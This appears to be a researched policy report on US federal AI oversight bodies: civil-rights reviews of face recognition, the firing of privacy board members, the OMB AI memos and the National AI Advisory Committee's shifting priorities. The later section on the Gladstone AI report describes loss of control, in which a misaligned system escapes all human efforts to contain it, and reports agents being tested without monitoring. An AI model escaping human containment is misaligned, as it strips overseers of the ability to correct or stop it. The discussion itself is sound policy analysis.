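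Laboratory tests also leave out much of what happens in practice, where investigators may search with a blurry image and an officer may trust the first name on the list too much. The commission had trouble finding out how often these problems occurred in the federal government, partly because DOJ and HUD officials declined to testify at its March 2024 briefing, as ID Tech reported. DOJ and DHS had interim policies on face recognition and HUD had none, according to The Record's *Federal civil rights watchdog sounds alarm over DOJ, DHS and HUD use*. The article also mentions wrongful arrests and biased access to housing among the harms in the report. Rochelle Garza, who chaired the commission, described "a concerning lack of federal oversight" at a briefing that FedScoop covered.

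EPIC's *Civil Rights Commission Releases Report on the Federal Government’s Use* (2024) singles out the commission's main recommendation, that Congress have NIST develop a testing protocol for agencies. A protocol for testing systems in actual use would help address the gap between laboratory and real-world performance. The commission also wanted a legal remedy for people harmed by federal face recognition, and wanted vendors to supply the training and updates that keep a system accurate for every group. It accepted that the technology was useful to federal agencies and did not ask for a ban, but warned that without safeguards the damage to civil rights could outweigh the benefits.

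The Commission on Civil Rights' press release, reprinted in SecurityInfoWatch's *U.S. Commission on Civil Rights releases report regarding federal adoption* (2024), stated that no law expressly regulated the federal government's use of face recognition or other AI. No statute dealt with federal face recognition in any detail, but the Office of Management and Budget had already ordered agencies to test such systems for unequal performance, with a deadline ten weeks after the press release.

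### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the 9/11 Commission recommended it. The board reports on whether the executive branch's counterterrorism programs adequately protect privacy and civil liberties. Its members can see classified material, which matters because the public cannot follow most of these programs and the people they affect rarely learn enough to sue. The National Security Commission had wanted to give the board wider powers over AI.

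The board published little about AI itself. It held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism in July 2024, and its staff issued a report on face recognition at airport checkpoints in May 2025. By then the board could no longer vote, because it had only one member and needed three for a quorum. On January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, the White House asked members Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten to resign within two days and dismissed them when they did not, as JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports. Trump also removed the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin.

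LeBlanc and Felten, a computer scientist, sued in February. The statute does not expressly say whether a president can fire members, so the court had to decide what Congress had implied. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled for the two men, writing that if the president could fire members at will, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The Justice Department argued on appeal that Congress had rewritten the statute in 2007 without clearly protecting members from removal, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). The White House argued more broadly that the Constitution lets the president remove anyone who exercises his executive authority, as quoted in Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of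 Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). That argument is weaker for this board than for most agencies, because the board can only investigate and advise.

The appeals court suspended the reinstatement in July 2025, finding that the government had met the "stringent requirements" for a stay (D.C. Circuit, 2025). In October the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The dispute was apparently still open in November 2026, when Hannah James of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, called for the court to side with the members. Her *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) warned that the outcome could affect other agencies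 too.

A victory would now restore only part of what the plaintiffs lost. Walton's order (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) let Felten serve until January 29, 2026 at the latest, and that date has passed. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but his return would not be enough to give the board a quorum.

Losing the board also undermines part of the Blueprint's reasoning. OSTP had excused security agencies from the Blueprint's principles on the understanding that other bodies would oversee them. The board was one of the few bodies outside the agencies that oversaw counterterrorism.

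### Reading the five signs

Their mandates explain much of what these bodies wrote. President Biden had asked OSTP for technology policy that promoted equity. The Civil Rights Commission's report was the yearly study, required by statute, of how well the government enforces civil rights law. The oversight board exists to weigh counterterrorism against liberty. No one had asked them about China, pathogens or machines that resist shutdown, so the fact that they wrote little about those subjects is only weak evidence that their members thought the subjects unimportant.

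More surprisingly, OSTP listed safety and effectiveness before discrimination. The sepsis model's poor performance counts as an accident, and OSTP gave such failures their own principle. It did not do the same for loss of control. OSTP assumed that a person could step in when a system failed, and asked only whether the agency or company would provide one.

The Blueprint is hard to score on concreteness because it has detailed practices but no budget, deadline or responsible official. The Civil Rights Commission was more specific about who should act, giving the main task to Congress and NIST.

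All three bodies looked for danger mainly in American systems, many of them belonging to the government. OSTP mentioned the nation's adversaries only to explain why security agencies had secrets to protect. The National Security Commission did almost the reverse in its chapter on autonomous weapons, where it trusted American procedures and worried about Russian and Chinese ones.

When goals conflicted, OSTP's answer depended on who was using the system. It wanted test results to be able to block a hospital or an employer from deploying a system, but it relaxed that demand for security agencies. The Civil Rights Commission would let agencies keep using face recognition while Congress and NIST worked on safeguards. By this measure, it was less strict than its language about abuses of power might suggest.

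Together, the documents put harm to rights first, with accidents fairly close behind. Misuse appears only on a small scale, and loss of control and competition with China are hardly mentioned.

### The objection about strategy and innovation

Defenders of the competition framing objected that if AI decides which country leads the world, a paper about biased hiring tools misses the larger danger, and its remedies could make that danger worse by slowing American companies. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warned in 2022 that recommendations like these could hold the country back against its rivals if lawmakers adopted them. The second Trump administration made a similar judgment in its January 2025 order on AI, which set the goal of "America's global AI dominance" and required the budget office to rewrite its rules to match.

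A different complaint, from a safety perspective, is that OSTP's AI Bill of Rights gave no practices suited to a danger as large as a biological weapon. OSTP did want developers to guard against foreseeable misuse, which could include weapons. But a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could still treat every demographic group equally, respect privacy and leave its users free to ask a human instead.

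The best reply to the first complaint is that most of the advice concerned decisions about individuals, such as who gets a benefit or whom the police should question. Checking an eligibility system for errors does little to slow a laboratory that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The National Security Commission had argued that officials will not use systems they cannot trust, so such checks may even speed adoption. This does not fully answer the Chamber's worry about private companies, because a rule covering every automated decision about credit, housing and jobs would be expensive, especially for small firms. Congress never wrote such a rule, and the advice became binding only on the government's own use of AI, where the costs are easier to observe.

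The second complaint is harder to answer. OSTP can be excused because it published the Blueprint before ChatGPT and because other bodies could deal with catastrophic risks. But a government relying only on the Blueprint would have been poorly prepared for the models of the following years.

### The budget office's two memos

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which manages the executive branch for the president, issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*, in March 2024 to set rules for how agencies use AI. Its strictest duties applied to two kinds of AI. *Rights-impacting* AI significantly affects someone's civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to government services. *Safety-impacting* AI significantly affects human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Both categories include only AI whose output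 is a principal basis for a decision or action, so a program that only corrects the spelling in a benefits letter would not count. The Center for American Progress (2024), a liberal think tank, counted 28 purposes that OMB presumed to fall into one of the two categories.

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace these duties to the Blueprint. Biden's 2023 executive order required OMB to use practices "derived from" the Blueprint and from NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. An earlier law had required OMB to consider the National Security Commission's work as well. OMB could have relied on any of these, but its definition of rights-impacting AI closely follows the Blueprint's scope, and some of its sentences on testing are identical to the Blueprint's. NIST's framework lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate, whereas OMB,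 like OSTP, named the harms that agencies had to prevent. OMB mostly left out the Blueprint's privacy principle. Friedler and Selbst offer the anecdotal explanation that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already covered privacy.

Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the 2024 memo, so she has a reason to find that her work lasted. But anyone can check the shared wording.

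Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The new budget director, Russell Vought, replaced the memo on April 3, 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) told agencies to adopt AI faster, remove "bureaucratic restrictions" and buy American products. It merged the earlier memo's two categories into one, *high-impact* AI, and presumed 15 kinds of use to be high-impact. These include biometric identification by law enforcement, decisions on benefits, and risk assessments of foreigners who want to enter the country.

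| Duty | 2024 memo (M-24-10) | 2025 memo (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year | April 3, 2026 |
| Testing before use | Under conditions as close as possible to real use; no use unless tests show benefits and adequate control of risks | Kept, in less detail; tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, data and risks, with special attention to underserved communities | Purpose, data and effects on civil rights and privacy; adds costs and the signature of whoever accepts the risk |
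| Independent review | By someone not directly involved in development | Kept |
| Monitoring | Human review at least once a year, with new tests | Periodic human review "where feasible" |
| Discrimination | Measure disparities between groups, reduce harmful ones, stop if the agency cannot control the risk of unlawful discrimination | No separate duty; assessments and monitoring must still consider civil rights |
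| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Kept |
| Notice to people harmed by a decision | Required, with exceptions | Dropped |
| Choice of a human instead | Required where practicable, with exceptions | Dropped, except in some pilot programs |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | Kept, "when appropriate" |
| Public consultation | Consult affected communities and seek public feedback | Offer a way to submit feedback, where appropriate |
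| Failure to comply | Stop using the AI | Kept |

Under the 2024 memo, for example, a border agency that wanted to match travelers' faces at its gates would have had to measure whether the gates made more errors for some groups, and to stop using them for decisions if it could not control the risk of unlawful discrimination. It would also have had to notify travelers of decisions against them and let people choose an officer instead where practicable, unless the gates served only to detect fraud. Under the 2025 memo, the agency must still test the gates, assess their effects on civil rights and offer an appeal when appropriate. But a single overall error rate, which can hide a high rate for a small group, might satisfy the testing requirement, and the agency does not have to let travelers choose an officer.

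The two documents are still more alike than the politics of 2025 would suggest. Friedler and Selbst consider the continuity more notable than the cuts. They point out that the new memo is about a third shorter, so some language may have been cut just to save words. That explanation is less plausible for notice and opt-out, where whole duties disappeared, or for equity, since Trump had also revoked Biden's orders on that subject. The new list of presumed uses leaves out election integrity and many uses in education, such as software that detects cheating.

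Much of the framework probably survived because Congress had required it. Laws passed in 2020 and 2022 required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and the 2022 law adopted principles from an order Trump had signed in 2020. Trump could therefore replace Biden's memo but not leave agencies without one. The laws didn't specify every duty, though, and OMB could have required much less of agencies. An administration devoted to AI dominance still kept the requirements to test systems, have them independently reviewed and switch off those that do not comply, which is some evidence against the claim that these safeguards cripple innovation.

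Both memos exempt intelligence agencies from the minimum practices and leave national security systems to separate rules. People who commented on a draft of the first memo in late 2023 feared that the national security exclusion would also exempt policing and immigration enforcement, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Both memos also let an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement if following it would raise the overall risk or be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The 2025 memo adds an exemption for small, temporary pilot programs, which should let people opt in or out "when possible".

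Vought also made it easier to take a system off the list. In 2024, only the chief AI officer could decide that a presumed use did not belong there, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Now "an appropriate agency official" can decide, but must notify the chief AI officer in writing. OMB receives the reasons if it asks for them, and the agency must still publish a summary.

### Compliance in 2026

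The new deadline gave agencies 16 more months to implement largely the same practices, but some were still not ready. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what FedScoop found when it asked 28 agencies about their progress shortly after April 3, 2026.

The Department of Veterans Affairs reported the most progress. It filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact systems in use, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and withdrew four others from use. The Labor Department reported full compliance, though it had only one high-impact system, a tool that removes personal information from documents. NASA also had only one. A spokesperson said the system had the proper safeguards, but the agency's own inventory showed that its independent review was unfinished. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of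 its two remaining high-impact systems.

Other agencies reduced the number of systems that had to comply. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that an AI records system was not high-impact after all, and the Energy Department did the same with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. These decisions may be correct, because an office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But they are hard to check from outside, and an agency that is late in complying has a reason to make them. Waivers were rare. The Energy Department had one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos that it did not classify as high-impact.

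The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services neither replied to FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory. They may have done the work without publishing it. A partial government shutdown had also limited Homeland Security for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution rejected this as an excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, noted that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

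Justice and Homeland Security are two of the three departments that the Civil Rights Commission had examined. By the deadline, DHS agents were using an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search a database for a biometric match. In this kind of search, the false positives that NIST reported can make an innocent person a suspect. DHS classed the app as high-impact, so it had to either test the app, assess its effects on civil rights and offer appeals where appropriate, or stop using it. Someone the app misidentifies may have a claim under other laws but cannot sue to enforce these duties, because Vought wrote that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public".

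## The National AI Advisory Committee before and after the change of president

The National Security Commission and the civil rights bodies had different members and mandates and worked in different years, so it is hard to tell which of these differences shaped their advice. The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) allows a cleaner comparison because the main thing that changed was the president it advised. It wrote for Joe Biden and then for Donald Trump under the same statute and chair, and 23 of the 27 people who served on it in January 2025 had been members since 2022.

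### The statute and the first members

Congress created the committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defense act. The Act lists competitiveness first among the committee's thirteen topics and legal rights twelfth, but its wording is more balanced than that order suggests. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) repeats the twelfth topic, which includes "ways to balance advancing innovation while protecting individual rights". The third topic covers progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. The tenth covers whether the government's AI program deals adequately with safety and security. Members who wanted to write about loss of control could have cited either of these two topics.

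Congress also required a subcommittee on law enforcement, so advice on how police use AI was part of the committee's job under any president. The subcommittee was to cover bias, data security, legal standards, and ways for police to adopt AI while limiting abuse. Its work on bias was to include whether government use of face recognition needs "additional oversight, controls, and limitations".

The secretary of commerce appoints the committee's members, who serve at the secretary's discretion. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists the first group, from April 2022. Twelve worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Anthropic, and seven were professors. The rest came from nonprofits, a software trade association and the AFL-CIO, the federation of labor unions. One member, Yll Bajraktari, had run the staff of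 the National Security Commission on AI. In the announcement, Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves called responsible AI development "instrumental to our strategic competition with China".

### The first-year report

In May 2023 the committee published its first-year report, which set 14 objectives and recommended 24 actions (NAIAC, 2023). In an opening letter, the chair, Miriam Vogel, who runs the nonprofit EqualAI, and the vice chair, James Manyika of Google, warned of errors, cyber intrusions, misinformation, bias and threats to privacy. These dangers fall under accidents, misuse and rights harm. None of the 24 actions is about loss of control or AI-assisted weapons.

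The members did make a competition argument in the introduction, where they warned against ceding leadership in AI to "those entities with less equitable and inclusive goals". They didn't name a country there, and they objected to these rivals because of how the rivals would treat people.

Most of the actions were about organizing the government. The committee wanted a senior AI official at every agency and a chief responsible AI officer to coordinate them. At least three agencies would try out NIST's voluntary risk framework and report back within a year. The National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates AI policy from the White House, would get at least six permanent employees in place of three on loan from other agencies. A new Emerging Technology Council, possibly led by the vice president, would treat civil rights, the economy and national security as "equal and overlapping policy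 considerations". The committee did not say which of the three should take priority in a conflict.

Only one action directly concerned civil rights enforcement, but it was among the most concrete. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division listed a single attorney for its work on AI, and the committee supported a budget increase of at least $4.45 million. It also suggested finding out whether the division needed more power to issue civil investigative demands, which force a company to hand over documents. The department's antitrust lawyers already had this power. A tenant rejected by a screening program usually cannot see what data the program used, and neither can the government's lawyers. The request for staff was less bold than it looks, because Congress had already funded 16 attorney positions for fiscal 2023, according to Nextgov/FCW's *President’s AI advisory committee says the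 government needs clearer leadership* (2023).

### The 2024 findings on AI safety

In November 2023 the government set up the AI Safety Institute, a testing center inside NIST, and the committee had to decide which risks the institute should focus on. The committee had already stated in October that concern about existential risk should not distract from existing risks and opportunities. It held two expert panels in March 2024 and published its conclusions in May as *Findings & Recommendations* (2024).

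The committee mainly argued that AI safety is "expansive". Its examples included a self-driving car that does not recognize people with darker skin as pedestrians, criminals who write phishing messages with a chatbot, and soldiers who feel detached from targets that a machine selects. It also included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but noted a debate about how much advanced models or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to them. It described the evidence for catastrophic risks as "for now, largely speculative", citing the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. Venkatasubramanian had helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The document does not mention China, and it refers to loss of control only indirectly, in a remark that alignment has been hard to measure.

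The committee recommended that the institute study simple decision software as well as frontier models, and effects on society as well as technical faults. It also called for "substantial funding" for research but gave no amount or deadline. Its best evidence was a survey which found that 86 percent of generative AI evaluations tested what a system could do, while few examined how people use it or how it affects society. The members also cited Chernobyl and the 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge as failures of both management and engineering.

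This is a good argument for testing systems in use, but a weaker one for giving the whole job to one small institute, whose budget was about $10 million. Agencies with civil rights lawyers could already investigate a biased hiring tool, while hardly anyone else in the civilian government could test whether a frontier model would help someone misuse a pathogen. The word "speculative" is also harder to defend now, because the laboratory results and criminal uses of AI in *International AI Safety Report 2026* are real evidence, even if they do not show how likely a catastrophe is.

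### The work on policing

The members named to the law enforcement subcommittee in April 2023 included an assistant chief of the Miami police, the head of AI at the data company Palantir, and a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union. Under the charter, a subcommittee cannot advise the president directly, and the full committee has to agree to its recommendations first.

Much of the committee's 2024 advice was about oversight of high-risk AI, including AI used by police, according to *NAIAC* (2025), NIST's list of the committee's publications. In February the committee called for mandatory public policies on the use of high-risk AI. It also proposed narrowing two exceptions to the public inventories in which agencies list their AI systems, one for "sensitive law enforcement" uses and one for common commercial products. In May it called for mandatory public summaries of how agencies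 use high-risk AI, and made a separate recommendation on privacy and data for protecting civil rights. In September it recommended field testing of law enforcement tools.

These papers put harm to people's rights first and accidents second. They are also relevant to the problems the US Commission on Civil Rights found with face recognition that year. Public summaries might have given the commission the error figures it could not get from agencies, and field tests would cover the everyday police work that laboratory tests leave out.

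### What Biden adopted

In an impact statement from May 2024, NAIAC lists eight of its recommendations that Biden's October 2023 executive order put into practice:

- chief AI officers at agencies
- a White House AI council
- use of NIST's risk framework across the government
- a national research resource that gives academics computing power and data
- easier immigration for AI experts
- recruitment of AI talent into government
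- an international framework for managing AI's risks and benefits
- partnerships to build large models for science, energy and national security

None of the eight is about civil rights enforcement or the police. Policing is absent because the committee wrote its papers on the subject after Biden had signed the order. But the committee had recommended civil rights enforcement five months before the order, so timing does not explain that omission. Biden did tell the attorney general to coordinate enforcement against AI discrimination, but an executive order cannot appropriate money or create new powers to demand documents.

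The committee had an interest in claiming influence, and several of these ideas had other sponsors. The plan for the research resource, for example, came from a separate task force, and the committee had only endorsed it. Even by the committee's own account, the advice the White House took was mostly about staffing and coordination.

Parts of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI survived after Trump revoked it. The Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memo kept chief AI officers. The National Science Foundation later announced an operations center for the National AI Research Resource, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

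### The report for Trump

The committee started adapting before Trump took office. The agenda for its December 12, 2024 meeting already included a draft "Initial Report for the New Administration" (NAIAC, 2024). Members approved a later draft on January 28, 2025, according to MeriTalk, and voted on a final version in March.

In the January draft, NAIAC (2025) told Trump that its recommendations "have been developed to align with the administration's stated AI priorities", and used footnotes to link them to executive orders from his first term. The committee also credited Trump with signing its founding Act on December 20, 2019. He vetoed the defense act that contained it, over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021. The mistake may have been careless, since the date belongs to the previous year's defense act, but it suited the committee's effort to show alignment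 with Trump.

The ten priorities are the workforce, AI literacy, education, science, health, government, small business, governance, "AI for the American people" and law enforcement. The members promised to further "America's competitiveness and leadership" and did not name China. They seem to have used the phrase to mean jobs, skills and AI adoption at home more than competition with a particular rival.

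The draft's tenth priority is misuse. The committee proposed a White House task force on AI-assisted scams, identity theft, blackmail and stalking, which would publish evidence on the threats within a year. Accidents come mainly under the eighth priority, governance, where the committee recommended guidelines for model security, more money for the AI Safety Institute and an international network of teams to respond to AI incidents. It compared the institute's $10 million budget with about $290 billion of venture capital invested in AI over five years. Harm to rights has no priority of its own, and the draft omits loss of control, although it mentions AI agents as a subject for research.

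Much of the 2025 draft repeats the committee's earlier advice but justifies it differently. In 2023 the committee had already asked for a fully staffed AI Initiative Office, help for small organizations, international use of NIST's framework and a multilateral research institute, all of which are in the draft. In 2024 it had defended the institute's funding as a way to understand many kinds of harm. In the draft, it described the funding as an investment in "American leadership in AI safety" that would give investors and customers confidence.

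The committee's explanation of public distrust changed more. In 2023 it wrote that the public would not trust AI without transparency, accountability and redress. In 2025 it wrote that "fear of AI" and a lack of AI literacy were holding back adoption, and proposed a national campaign to teach the basics. Both explanations could be true, but the second places the fault with the public's understanding of AI rather than with how AI is used. If people distrust a benefits system because it makes mistakes they cannot appeal, a course on how AI works will not help them much.

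The fate of the earlier civil rights advice is the best test of whether the substance changed as well.

| Earlier recommendation | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| More money and staff for civil rights enforcement on AI (2023) | Absent |
| Consider new powers to demand documents in discrimination cases (2023) | Absent |
| A White House technology council with civil rights as one of three equal concerns (2023) | Absent; a senior White House official would oversee AI work |
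| Treat bias as part of AI safety (2024) | The institute covers risks to "individuals", but bias is not mentioned there |
| Public policies and summary reports on high-risk AI (2024) | Absent |
| Fewer exceptions to the public inventories (2024) | Absent |
| Field testing of police tools (2024) | Absent |
| Guidance for agencies on trustworthy AI, including bias (2023) | Kept, with "continuous oversight and the mitigation of bias" |

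The item in the last row did survive. The draft even cites the AI Bill of Rights as a basis for the guidance, along with Trump's 2020 order and NIST's framework. It says agencies should "develop and enforce" the guidelines, which is stronger than a general wish for fairness. But this is the last bullet in a list of things a new AI leadership team could oversee. An earlier bullet mentions "empowering agencies that may otherwise see AI integration purely from the risk perspective", which suggests that the members expected caution to give way to speed more often than the reverse. The draft mentions bias once more, as something small businesses may need help to avoid.

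The committee's treatment of policing changed the most. The draft's "AI in Law Enforcement" priority is entirely about crimes that people commit with AI, so the concern has shifted from police violating rights to criminals misusing AI. Such misuse is serious, particularly for people harassed with fake nude images. The members kept some concern for liberty, warning the proposed task force about free speech and "overcriminalization" and suggesting laws that would give people control over their biometric data, but nothing in the section would help someone whom police arrest because of a false match.

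The committee may have dropped these proposals without changing its mind about them. The draft is short, covers only near-term steps, and also omits the earlier proposals on climate and immigration. The committee didn't withdraw its earlier papers. Members may also have decided that a request for civil rights lawyers would fail and keep the rest of their advice from being heard. Omitting it would then be a sensible tactic, but the president would still get no advice from them on the subject. So the committee mostly changed how it justified its proposals, though on civil rights enforcement and police oversight it also changed what it proposed.

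The committee's priorities most likely changed because it was writing for a new president. New members probably don't explain the change, because there were only four, all appointed in September 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024). Rivalry with China is also a poor explanation, because the first draft for Trump does not name China and the rivalry had hardly changed in the three months since the paper on police tools.

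In the coverage of the two votes, nobody on the committee explained the omissions. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025) quotes three members at the January meeting. Vogel commended the administration for its early attention to AI and called the recommendations "the start of a dialog". Susan Gonzales, who led the work on literacy, hoped to "lower fear", and Trooper Sanders, who led the work on jobs, spoke about helping displaced workers. In Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025), an unnamed person familiar with the report said in March that the priorities "remain focused on competitiveness, workforce, AI literacy, AI education and so forth", as the statute required. The statute puts competitiveness first, but it also lists legal rights and set up a subcommittee to consider bias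 in policing.

By March the committee had renamed the governance priority "AI standards and governance". It is unclear whether the committee had kept the reference to the AI Bill of Rights.

This advice had little visible effect on the new administration. In April 2025 Trump created an AI education task force and a student competition. Both resemble the committee's ideas, but there is no sign that the committee prompted them. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included testing models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks and evaluating adversaries' systems. Bias was not among them, so the committee had failed to persuade the administration to adopt an "expansive" idea of safety.

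### After the March 2025 vote

The committee still formally exists but appears largely inactive. In its second year it met in public almost every month, according to its *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Year Two Insights Report* (2024). NIST said on a page updated in July 2026 that no meetings were scheduled. It was still accepting nominations but no longer published the members' names, which readers had to request by email.

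The original members' terms ended in April 2025, a month after the final vote, and the law enforcement subcommittee members' terms ended in March 2026. These dates come from NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee*, a saved copy of its old web page. Only the four members whose terms began in September 2024 had later end dates, in September 2027. The charter requires at least nine members and two meetings a year. Unless the secretary of commerce has made new appointments, the committee has fewer members than the charter requires.

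Many other committees fared worse. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) cites a count by the journal *Nature* that more than 100 science-focused federal committees have ended under the second Trump administration. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counts 150 at science agencies in 2025 alone. The two counts probably differ because they cover different committees. A panel on long COVID closed before it had met. The White House called the dissolved committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", and NASA described the end of its astrophysics committee as a merger. Some of the committees surely did overlap, but former members told NPR in *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026) that agencies are now less accountable to the public.

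A federal committee that had been studying the responsible use of AI in government since about October 2024 was among those shut down. The Fulcrum reported that its members learned of this in an email on February 25, 2025.

NAIAC had better legal protection because Congress exempted it from the two-year limit on advisory committees. Its charter runs until September 2028 unless someone with the authority ends or renews it sooner. It was also cheap, at about $750,000 a year plus two staff positions. But a committee cannot do useful work if nobody fills its seats or calls its meetings, even if it still exists by law. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board ended up in a similar position when it lost its quorum. Trump fired that board's members, while most of NAIAC's members reached the end of their terms.

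Congress could revive or replace the advisory committee when it renews the Act. The House science committee held a hearing in January 2026 to prepare for the renewal. The hearing's background paper describes the work of the agencies involved, from NIST to the Department of Energy, but does not mention the advisory committee.

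## Four reports of 2024 that weighed catastrophic risk against competition

In March 2024 a company working for the State Department warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, threaten human extinction, and it wanted Congress to outlaw the training of the largest models. Two months later the National AI Advisory Committee called the evidence for catastrophic risks from AI largely speculative. Four senators, a board at the Department of Homeland Security and a task force of House members also weighed similar dangers before the end of the year.

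The Senate and House groups consisted of lawmakers, so they were not advisory bodies in the usual sense. They are included here because neither could make rules. Both consulted outside experts and wrote recommendations for the committees that draft bills. According to Lawfare, when critics complained that the senators' report contained no legislation, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer replied that its purpose was to inform committees. Unlike most advisers, Schumer also decided which bills reached the Senate floor.

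### Gladstone's plan for the State Department

Gladstone AI had four employees and ran technical briefings on AI for government officials. Two of its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, began briefing the government in 2021. Many officials agreed the risks were serious but said another department should deal with them, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Late in 2021 the brothers found an office that would take up the subject, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, the bureau hired Gladstone for $250,000 to write a report that would help it decide whether to add AI to the dangers it monitors.

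In *Defense in Depth*, the summary of their action plan, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) described two main dangers. The first was weaponization, in which someone uses advanced AI to build or carry out a catastrophic attack. The attacker might not need to develop the AI, because American companies guarded their models so poorly that a rival could steal one. The second was loss of control, which they defined as a failure of alignment in a system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact".

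Gladstone traced both dangers largely to a race among American companies, each of which had a reason to put speed before safety. It saw competition as a cause of the danger, whereas the National Security Commission on AI had treated it as a contest that the United States had to win. Gladstone's plan discusses a race between countries mainly in its last part, as something that could lead to war or to accidents as deadly as weapons of mass destruction.

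The plan has five parts. In the first one to three years, the executive branch would set up an observatory to track advanced AI, impose interim safeguards on developers and tighten export controls on the AI supply chain. Meanwhile, it would train officials, write contingency plans and pay for research on safety and alignment. From about the fourth year, a new Frontier AI Systems Administration would license the development and release of advanced models, and Congress would create civil and criminal liability for the harm they cause. The last step would be a treaty, with an international agency to check compliance.

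Licensing would depend mostly on how much computation a developer uses to train a model. Gladstone reasoned from what it called the breakout timeline, a term that echoes nuclear policy. This is the time someone would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the best existing one. In its worked example, Gladstone aimed to keep that time at 18 months for a model like GPT-4, even on worst-case assumptions, to give the government time to respond.

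The numbers in that example caused most of the argument. They appear in a long review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares many of Gladstone's worries. As Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, explained, a first set of duties would apply from 10^23 training operations and a stricter set from 10^24. From 10^25, Gladstone considered the risk of losing control too high for anyone to train a model at all. One outside estimate put GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, about twice that ceiling, so the example would have banned a kind of model that millions of people were already using. (TIME described the example ceiling as just above GPT-4, which does not match these figures.)

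Gladstone replied under the review that the numbers were only examples of how to calculate a threshold, and that regulators should choose their own. Mowshowitz accepted this but expected readers to treat the numbers as proposals. He would have put the ban no lower than 10^27. A ceiling of 10^25 implies that the models of early 2024 were already too dangerous to build, while his implies that only later models would be.

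Gladstone acknowledged that computation is also a poor long-term measure of danger. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable systems with less computation, so a fixed ceiling protects less each year. Gladstone suggested that the agency might block the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that this could hurt American industry and be unworkable. Readers of Mowshowitz's review added that a legal limit on computation would push researchers to find ways around it.

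### The quality of Gladstone's evidence

Gladstone worked on the plan for 13 months and spoke to more than 200 people, including AI company executives, cybersecurity researchers, weapons experts and national security officials, according to Egan in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. The plan used these interviews mainly for anecdotes. Mowshowitz found that it relied on three people's accounts for its claim that leading companies had no adequate protection against loss of control. One account described a company testing autonomous agents without any monitoring. A skeptic could assume that these were the three most worried people out of 200, and Mowshowitz wanted to know what share of the interviewees thought their own company was unprepared.

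Gladstone also collected estimates of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe during 2024, which ranged from 4 to 20 percent. It did not define the outcome clearly enough to score the estimates well. No such catastrophe happened, but that is only weak evidence against the estimates, because even the highest left an 80 percent chance of none. Mowshowitz knew of no case of anyone stealing a leading company's model weights, and he suspected that nobody had yet seriously tried.

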